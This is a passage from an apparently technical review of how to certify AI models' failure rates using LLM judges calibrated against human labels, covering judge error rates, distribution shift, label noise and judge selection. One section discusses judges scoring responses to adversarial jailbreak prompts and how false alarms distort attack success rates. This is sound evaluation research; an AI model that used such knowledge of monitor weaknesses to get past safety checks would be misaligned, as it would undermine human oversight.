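A real model has only one failure rate on each dataset, so Feng and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.99 instead. Certifying the model is a type I error if its failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and refusing to certify it is a type II error if its failure rate is below the tolerance.

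The tests ranked in the same order as in the simulations. The known-rates test had the most power on all three datasets. The PPI tests often beat the judge-based test, especially with poor judges, as the theory predicts.

The judge-based test also compared better with the direct test when the classifier under test failed more often. In the running example, the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 gave about the same power as the direct test. For a model that fails 41% of the time, with a tolerance of 0.50 and the same 100 human labels, the requirement of Theorem 5.4 drops from 0.76 to 0.38. The judge-based test then has a power of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the direct test.

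Qwen2.5-0.5B's true failure rate on the hate speech data is 41%, so the experiment was run under conditions that favour judges. In the four single runs analysed earlier, Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 44% of this classifier's labels. Given these two rates, the judge's TPR determines its FPR. The judge satisfies the ρ² > 1/2 rule if its TPR is above about 0.86, which would put its FPR below about 0.15. The rule would be far harder for the same judge to satisfy with a model that rarely fails.

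The experiments provide little evidence about the power of either test at low tolerances. A classifier that is wrong 41% of the time can correctly be certified only at tolerances above 41%, so below that the curve measures only type I error. The tested models are also very small (0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters), and Alpaca-7B is old. In two of the three datasets, a "failure" is a classification error rather than unsafe behaviour. For example, calling a harmless tweet hateful counts as a failure, just as missing real hate speech does.

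A certification test that allows only two labels also needs a rule for ambiguous responses before it can begin. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the authors labelled 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous, and put 108 in the ambiguous group. They had chosen many responses on which automatic judges disagreed.

Feng and colleagues drew the calibration responses and the judge-labelled responses at random from the same dataset, so the judge's error rates were the same in both. A developer can't assume the rates will match for a new model.

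### Two judges that must agree

For Jigsaw, Feng and colleagues used two judges with different prompts, one listing the kinds of unsafe content and the other the kinds of safe content. The pair flagged a classification only if both judges marked it as wrong. The researchers report that the pair had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than either prompt alone, and the lowest type II error.

The lower FPR makes sense, but the higher TPR doesn't. If both judges have to flag a failure, the pair catches only the failures both catch, so its TPR can't be higher than either judge's. The single-prompt runs may have differed from the pair in some other way, such as the judge model. Otherwise, the description of the voting rule or the result must be wrong.

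Requiring two judges to agree can still raise power by removing false alarms. Suppose each judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, and their mistakes are independent. Counting a failure only when both judges flag it gives a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.04. In the running example (a tolerance of 0.25, a failure rate of 0.15 and 100 human labels), this raises the power from 0.67 to 0.96.

Requiring both judges to flag a failure reduces power when the judges mainly miss failures. If each has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, the pair has a TPR of 0.64, and power falls from 0.77 to 0.65. This calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is optimistic because two language models are likely to misjudge the same comments. Two judges that always make the same mistakes are no better than one. The developer can measure the pair's actual TPR and FPR on the calibration set,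 provided the rule was chosen using other data.

### Recent judges on human preferences

Lee and colleagues asked whether recent judges are good enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. They used human votes from Chatbot Arena on comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. The judges were three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-4.1 in its full, mini and nano versions.

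Two rates were estimated for each of seven judges: how often the judge agreed with people who preferred Alpaca, and how often it agreed with people who preferred the other model. By these estimates, none of the judges would reduce the variance at any win rate, though Opus 4.6 was among the closest to doing so.

The plot doesn't come with a list of error rates, but the boundary itself has a simple form. The ρ² > 1/2 rule is equivalent to

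TPR(1−TPR)/(1−R_M) + FPR(1−FPR)/R_M < (TPR − FPR)².

The left side depends on the failure rate. Its smallest possible value is the square of √(TPR(1−TPR)) + √(FPR(1−FPR)), so a judge is inside the region if

√(TPR(1−TPR)) + √(FPR(1−FPR)) < TPR − FPR.

For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, this gives the 85.4% mentioned earlier. Using a judge outside the region is worse than using human labels alone at every failure rate, no matter how many responses the judge grades.

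Lee and colleagues conclude that whether a judge falls inside the region depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the judge. On Chatbot Arena, none of the judges they evaluated falls inside it. In an appendix, they repeat the exercise with four judges on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, to estimate how often people prefer GPT-4's responses. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model that was outside the region on Chatbot Arena, is inside it on AlpacaEval. Their poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning states that no evaluated judge is inside the region "yet", which is true only of Chatbot Arena.

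Being inside the region means that some win rates would qualify, but not necessarily all. GPT-4 wins 85% of its comparisons on Chatbot Arena. If its win rate on AlpacaEval were similar, a balanced judge would need to be 90.7% accurate.

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena. They randomly split the votes 100 times, using 10% to calibrate GPT-4.1-mini and the rest to estimate the win rates of six models. The correction removed most of the bias, and the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But since this judge is outside the region, the calibration votes alone should have given a more precise estimate of Alpaca's win rate.

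Ranking the six models by their estimates makes the noise visible. The table shows how often the estimated ranking exactly matched the human ranking.

| Judge | Share of votes for calibration | Raw judge labels | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction improved the rankings from the two judges whose raw labels put the models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 already had the order nearly right, and correcting its labels with a small calibration set made the ranking worse. With four times as many calibration votes, the correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking too, though its raw ranking was worse in that run, presumably because fewer votes were left for the test. The table has no row for a ranking based on the calibration votes alone, which a developer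 would need to decide whether the judge was worth using.

### Reading the published error rates of safety judges

Preferences between chatbots are partly a matter of taste, so a judge of safety might do better than a judge of preferences. Researchers often check safety judges against human labels, but the figures they publish can mislead a developer who puts them straight into the theorem.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts annotated 270 responses that an automated judge had graded. The paper lists a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. These are shares of all 270 responses, or 10 false alarms and 26 missed failures. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the responses were unsafe and 75 were safe. The judge therefore flagged about 13% of the safe responses and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

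In the running example, this difference determines whether the judge meets the condition. With the published TPR of 0.904 and FPR of 0.037, the judge would meet it (0.75 against a required 0.47), and the judge-based test would have a power of 0.97. With the correct rates of 0.87 and 0.13, the judge fails the condition (0.54 against a required 0.98), and the power is 0.66, lower than that of a direct test with 100 human labels. A developer who relied on the published figures would wrongly expect near-certain certification.

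The paper also treats its measured rates of unsafe responses as lower bounds, because the judge's misses outnumber its false alarms. They do in the validation sample, where 72% of responses were unsafe. But a judge with the same error rate on safe and unsafe responses understates the failure rate only when the true rate is above 50%. If a model failed 15% of the time, this judge would flag about 24% of its responses as unsafe.

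*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's judgments with human labels on 200 responses and reports 93% agreement. People labeled 112 responses unsafe and 88 safe. Together with the agreement rate, these counts imply that the judge caught 99 unsafe responses, missed 13 and wrongly flagged one safe response, suggesting a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.88 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01.

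But the researchers had selected 100 responses that the judge flagged and 100 that it didn't, so if the judge rarely flags anything, flagged responses are heavily overrepresented in the sample. In the sample, 99% of flagged responses and 13% of unflagged ones were unsafe. Suppose the judge flags 10% of a model's responses and these two shares stay the same. The true failure rate is then 21.6%, more than double the flag rate, and the judge catches only 46% of failures. Its ρ² is 0.39, too low for the judge-based test to be worthwhile under the simpler rule. The 13% would probably be lower for a safer model, so these figures are only illustrative, but they cast doubt on the paper's description of its harmful response rates as only "mild under-estimates".

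Hard cases, by contrast, make judges look less accurate than they usually are. In the human audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 unambiguous responses, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, matched it on 102. Both are probably more accurate on ordinary responses, because the audit deliberately included many on which judges disagreed.

Some researchers compare judges only with each other. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a DeepSeek-based judge and Llama Guard agree on 90% of 400 responses, yet the DeepSeek-based judge passes 26 of the 62 that Llama Guard flags. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the DeepSeek-based judge missed those 26 or Llama Guard flagged them wrongly.

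### Applying the condition to two safety judges

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting language models that accept audio, gives the full counts that the theorem needs. Annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe responses and 43 of the 314 safe ones, for a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.14. (Using these rates assumes that the researchers, who stratified the sample, did not do so by the judge's own label. The same applies to the 270 responses above.)

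The next table applies the theorem to both judges at two failure rates, with 10,000 judge labels at each rate. The first setting is the running example, with 100 human labels. The second is closer to the failure rates of recent models. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected responses from four large Chinese models to 538 risky queries in plain Chinese. Between 0.93% and 3.35% of each model's responses (5 to 18 responses) were unsafe, according to labels that several language models produced and experts partly audited. The second setting therefore has a failure rate of 3%, a tolerance of 5%, and 630 human labels, enough to give the direct test a power of 0.80.

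| | Judge in *SARSteer* | Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 0.98 and 0.14 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| Youden's index squared | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Required at R_M = 0.15, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Power (direct test: 0.79) | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Required at R_M = 0.03, α = 0.05 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Power (direct test: 0.80) | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Both judges are inside the region that Lee and colleagues describe, unlike the seven judges on Chatbot Arena. By the ρ² rule, the first judge reduces the variance when the failure rate is between about 17% and 97%, and the second when it is between about 31% and 69%. Neither range includes the failure rates that Yang and colleagues measured on plain queries.

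At a failure rate of 3%, the judge in *SARSteer* would need an FPR below about 0.028, a fifth of its actual FPR, to meet the condition. A combined estimator would help little at this rate. Even with unlimited judge labels, it would make each human label worth only 1.18 labels with this judge and 1.14 with the other. At a failure rate of 15%, these figures rise to 1.89 and 1.59, so both judges would be useful.

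Even the favourable result in the running example is uncertain. With a TPR of 0.98, the condition requires an FPR below about 0.146. The estimate of 0.137 comes from 314 safe responses, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.18. A developer would need thousands of labelled safe responses to establish whether this judge meets the condition, many more than they would need to certify the model by direct testing.

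### False alarms alone can rule out a judge

*AICompanionBench* (2026) reports false-positive rates from 3% to 90% for 20 judges that look for harm in conversations between people and AI companions. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of harmless conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 6% and 8%.

Confirming that a judge meets the theorem's condition requires both its FPR and its TPR, but a high enough FPR is sufficient to rule it out. In the running example, even a judge that catches every failure needs an FPR below 0.16. Fourteen of the 20 judges are above that limit, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. At a failure rate of 3% and a tolerance of 5%, the limit falls to 0.03. Only one judge, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, has an FPR that low, and it would need to catch nearly every failure to meet the condition.

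These rates come from one task and one set of prompts. Companion conversations are long and often ambiguous, and the same models may raise fewer false alarms on plain requests for dangerous instructions. Opus 4.6 came closer than most judges to the favourable region on Chatbot Arena, but raised more than twice as many false alarms as Sonnet 4.6 on the companion conversations. A developer therefore can't infer a judge's FPR from its general ability or its results on another task.

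## What happens if the judge's error rates change, or the human labels are wrong?

Calibrating a judge works only if its error rates are the same on the calibration set as on the responses it labels afterwards. Drawing the calibration set at random from the tested model's own outputs ensures this, but reusing a set from an earlier model may not. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle a difference in failure rate between the two models. But if the judge's TPR or FPR is different on the new model's responses, no method can correct for that without new human labels.

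### A different failure rate

Lee and colleagues consider it plausible that a judge keeps the same TPR and FPR, because developers normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only these two rates from the calibration set, so the share of unsafe responses in that set doesn't bias it. Other methods use quantities that depend on the failure rate, such as the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe in Tenenbein's estimator. By Bayes' rule, this share falls when failures become rarer.

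Suppose an earlier model failed 30% of the time, a new model fails 15% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 on both. The table shows what each method would estimate for the new model with large samples.

| Method | What it takes from the old labels | Estimate (truth: 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Failure rate | 30% |
| Plain PPI | Failure rate minus flag rate | 16.5% |
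| PPI++ or Tenenbein's estimator | Shares of flagged and unflagged responses that are unsafe | 18.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen | TPR and FPR | 15% |

The error is dangerous when the new model is worse than the old one. If the old model failed 10% of the time and the new one fails 25%, PPI++ estimates a failure rate of 19.1%. With 100 human labels and a tolerance of 25%, the new model would pass most of the time.

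PPI++ can also give the right answer here if its weight is 1 divided by Youden's index. In the table's example, this gives 0.30 + (0.185 − 0.32)/0.90 = 0.15. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with this weight is the Rogan–Gladen correction, so the gain in precision disappears. That gain came from direct evidence about the tested model, and an old calibration set contains no such evidence.

### A different TPR or FPR

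If the judge's rates change, the corrected estimate is wrong by

[R_M·(change in TPR) + (1 − R_M)·(change in FPR)] / (Youden's index in the calibration set).

This is Fiedler's formula, converted from accuracy to failure rates. The next table applies it to a judge with a TPR of 0.95 that a developer calibrated at an FPR of 0.05.

| True failure rate | Estimate if the FPR is now 0.02 | Estimate if the FPR is now 0.10 |
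|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.3% | 6.5% |
| 15% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 29.2% |

If the judge's FPR falls after calibration, the test becomes unsafe even though the judge has improved, because the developer subtracts false alarms that no longer occur. With a tolerance of 25%, the test enforces a limit of about 27.4%. If the calibration set has 15 failures and 85 safe responses, a model right at the tolerance passes about 25% of the time instead of 5%. With ten times as many labels from before the change, it passes about 85% of the time, because the extra labels shrink the safety margin without reducing the bias.

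A rise in the judge's FPR is safe but reduces power. If the FPR rises to 0.10, the power for a model that fails 15% of the time drops from 0.99 to 0.66.

### Why the rates depend on the tested model

A judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider. Judges understate the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they can't always recognise. The paper advises calibrating each model-judge pair separately.

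Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured 56 such pairs on a multiple-choice exam. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and calibrating it took about 30% fewer human labels than direct testing for the same precision. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as direct testing. (These figures assume free judge labels and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers in the calibration set.)

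A judge's error rates can differ greatly between two tested models, even when the models have similar ability. Fiedler had two judges grade the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with the final answers removed. In the table, a wrong answer counts as a failure.

| Judge | Tested model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.01 |
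| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Gemma 3 was wrong 23% of the time and Qwen 28%. When Fiedler calibrated Mistral Large on Qwen's answers and applied the correction to Gemma 3, the estimated failure rate was 76%. Calibrating on Gemma 3 and testing Qwen would underestimate the failure rate. Mistral Large flagged only 17% of Qwen's answers, less than its false positive rate on Gemma 3, so Algorithm 1 would certify Qwen at a tolerance of 25% despite its 28% error rate.

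A judge's error rates can also depend on how the tested models are prompted. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to flag invented facts. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 of 0.92, but its FPR ranged from 3% to 33% across six ways of prompting. The extremes come from only 38 and 21 responses, and a test did not establish that the rates differ. The reference labels also came from another language model instead of people. A second comparison, on 300 matched cases, did find a distortion. One kind of pressure raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels.

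Such differences can change a judge's average FPR even if its behaviour on each kind of response stays the same. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of short safe responses and 10% of long ones. If 62.5% of the safe calibration responses are short, its average FPR is 0.05. The FPR would be 0.02 for a new model that gives only short responses and 0.10 for one that gives only long responses.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating TPR and FPR separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the results. Feng and colleagues also propose separate rates as future work. Separate rates correct for a change in the mix of groups, but only when the developer has recorded the features that define them. They also require splitting the calibration set, which has only 15 failures to begin with. Chen and colleagues list errors that vary with the input or its difficulty as an open problem.

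### One calibration set for several models

Tests that share a calibration set also share its errors, even if the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model. In the running example, the calibration set accounts for about 96% of each result's variance, so the correlation between any two results is about 0.96.

If ten borderline models each have a 5% chance of passing and each has its own calibration set, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and usually only one does. If they share a calibration set, that chance is about 9%, but when any pass, five or six do on average. An auditor who sees ten certificates based on the same 100 human labels should therefore not treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

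Sharing a calibration between two models can help when comparing how often they fail. The estimated FPR cancels, and Fiedler shows that the estimated difference in failure rates is the difference in flag rates divided by Youden's index. But if the judge's error rates differ between the models, the bias doesn't cancel. In the biology example, shared calibration made Gemma 3 look 33 percentage points less accurate than Qwen, when it was actually 4.8 points more accurate. In one of Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in judge quality made the shared correction worse than no correction.

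### Judging responses to adversarial prompts

Researchers usually check safety judges on fixed test sets, then use the judges on responses to adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a model's safety training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines how changes in the attack, the tested model and the kind of harm can make a judge less accurate on these responses.

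The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods, ranging from asking directly to automatically searching for a prompt that works. People labelled 6,642 of the responses, and the researchers compared these labels with those of four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

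The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. On a balanced set, 58% accuracy means a Youden's index of only 0.16. Changing the threshold for flagging a response would not have made JailJudge reliable. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the chance that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

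These figures come from an unusually hard sample, because people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, based on StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The printed percentages are reversed, but the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm scores, which fits the counts.) The fifth judge had therefore misclassified all the harmless responses, and other judges were likely to misclassify them too.

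Suppose the fifth judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and another judge flags half of those but only 1% of the rest. The second judge then has an FPR of 50% in this sample but about 1.5% across all safe responses. The experiment is good evidence that judges can't reliably identify each other's false alarms, but it doesn't provide a TPR or FPR that a developer could use in a certification test.

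The study also shows that false alarms can inflate an attack's measured success rate when it makes repeated attempts. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. With an FPR of 1% and independent errors, a hundred safe responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the method that looked most successful became the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

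*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers several remedies:

- Collect several flagged responses to a request before concluding that an attack worked.
- Multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.
- Use ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which the judges did best. Their average accuracy there is 70%, compared with 57% on all requests (a figure caption gives 53%).
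- Test new judges on JudgeStressTest, 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly.

The first two make claims about attacks more credible, but they don't help certify a model. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't count the harmful responses the judge missed, so it can't give an upper limit on the failure rate. ReliableBench changes the population, so a certificate based on it would cover only those 41 requests. Its 70% figure is probably also too high, because the researchers chose requests that the judges graded accurately.

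Averaging several judges doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Checking whether the rates have changed

A developer can't count on noticing a change from the judge's labels alone. A negative estimated failure rate is one warning, but most changes don't produce one. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that common reliability statistics can't be relied on to reveal a change either. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short answers that Zhu had constructed so that the correct grades were known. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's grades and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.7% of its decisions wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the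 answers being graded.

Checking the rates therefore takes new human labels, often more than direct testing does. Detecting a fall in FPR from 0.05 to 0.02 with a power of 0.80 at the 5% level takes about 250 safe responses, even if the old rate is known exactly. If the model fails 15% of the time, people would have to label nearly 300 responses to find that many safe ones. With nearly 300 labels, the direct test would certify that the model's failure rate is below a tolerance of 25% more than 99% of the time.

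Finding no significant difference in a judge's error rates between two models is weak reassurance that they can share a calibration. On mathematics questions, Fiedler's 95% intervals for the difference in Youden's index between the two tested models included zero for both judges. Shared calibration still made Gemma 3 look significantly worse than Qwen, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge, although the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

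### Random errors in the human labels

So far the human label has counted as the truth, but a single labeller can make a mistake or disagree with what a panel of experts would decide after discussion. Suppose the panel's decision is the truth and a single labeller gets 5% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe responses wrong, at random. This rate is realistic, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers agreed with 95% of the labels when they reviewed 90 assignments from outside labellers, who had to pass a quiz first.

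The table shows the effect in the running example, where the model fails 15% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05.

| | Perfect human labels | 5% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate by human labels | 15% | 18.5% |
| Estimated TPR | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Estimated FPR | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ρ² | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Power of the direct test | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Power of the judge-based test | 0.99 | 0.40 |

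If human labellers mark 5% of safe responses as unsafe, the judge seems to miss a quarter of failures, even though it is as good as before. Safe responses are so common that these errors add many false failures to the calibration set, and the judge correctly passes most of them. Both tests become too strict, and the judge-based test loses its advantage.

Lee and colleagues' result for calibration sets with a different failure rate also fails to hold when the labels contain random errors. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses and the same labelling errors, the estimated TPR is 0.905 and the estimated FPR is 0.095. For a model with a true failure rate of 15%, the corrected estimate is then 11.1%, and a test meant to enforce a 25% limit enforces a 27.5% limit. This happens because the estimated rates depend on how many safe responses can be mislabelled, even though the judge's true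 rates are the same in both sets.

A developer who knows the labellers' error rates can correct for them with the same formula as for a judge. In the running example, (0.185 − 0.05)/0.90 gives back 15%. Choi and colleagues extend their method to imperfect human labels. Their correction of the judge's error rates requires that the human error rates are known and that, given the true label, human mistakes are independent of the judge's. To estimate the human error rates, the developer needs more accurate labels, such as those from an expert panel that reviews a subset.

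### Errors that people and the judge share

Human and judge errors are not independent when people and the judge overlook the same failures. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time, but a third of its failures are subtle, and both people and the judge treat these as safe. The model's failure rate is then 20% according to the human labels. The judge appears to have a TPR of 0.95, although it catches only 65% of all failures.

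With 100 human labels and a tolerance of 25%, the direct test certifies this unsafe model about 30% of the time and the judge-based test about 64%. The judge-based test has more power to show that the human-labelled failure rate is below the tolerance, so it is more likely to give the wrong answer when the human labels consistently miss some failures. Adding more human or judge labels would make a false certificate more likely.

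Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate inherits any bias in the human labels, and suggest that future methods treat the true label as unobserved. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure, but suggest defining the target through the distribution of human judgements where people disagree for good reasons. A certificate could then concern, for example, the share of responses that at least a third of labellers consider unsafe. Zhu avoids the problem by constructing answers with known grades, but this method can't measure how often a real model fails.

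### Choosing the judge on the calibration set

Even with perfect human labels, choosing the judge by its results on the calibration set raises the type I error, as Feng and colleagues warn, by an amount that depends on the judges. Suppose five candidates each have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0, make mistakes independently, and label a calibration set of 25 failures and 75 safe responses. The developer keeps the one that catches the most failures. The table shows how often a borderline model passes at a tolerance of 25%, with and without the pseudo-counts that Lee and colleagues use.

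| | One judge, chosen beforehand | Best of five | Best of five with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 12.5% | 44% | 32% |
| Algorithm 1 with pseudo-counts | 5% | 23% | 1.5% |

There is a 31% chance that at least one of the five catches all 25 failures. When that happens, Algorithm 1 without pseudo-counts leaves almost no margin for error in the TPR, and testing at the 1% level instead of 5% barely changes the cut-off. Bonferroni's correction works only if each test keeps its error rate below the stricter level, so a developer using it here also needs the pseudo-counts.

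The inflation is smaller for judges with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. Choosing the highest of five estimated TPRs raises the type I error from about 3% to 7%. Choosing by Youden's index is safer for such judges because it tends to select one whose TPR is overestimated and whose FPR is underestimated, and these errors have opposite effects on the cut-off.

A separate validation set removes the selection problem but uses up human labels. If the developer splits 100 labels evenly between choosing a judge and calibrating it, the power in the running example falls from 0.99 to 0.87. With a Bonferroni correction instead, it falls to 0.94.

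However, the validation labels can come from an earlier model. If the judge behaves differently on the new model, the developer may choose a worse judge and lose power, but the test stays valid as long as its calibration set comes from the new model's outputs.
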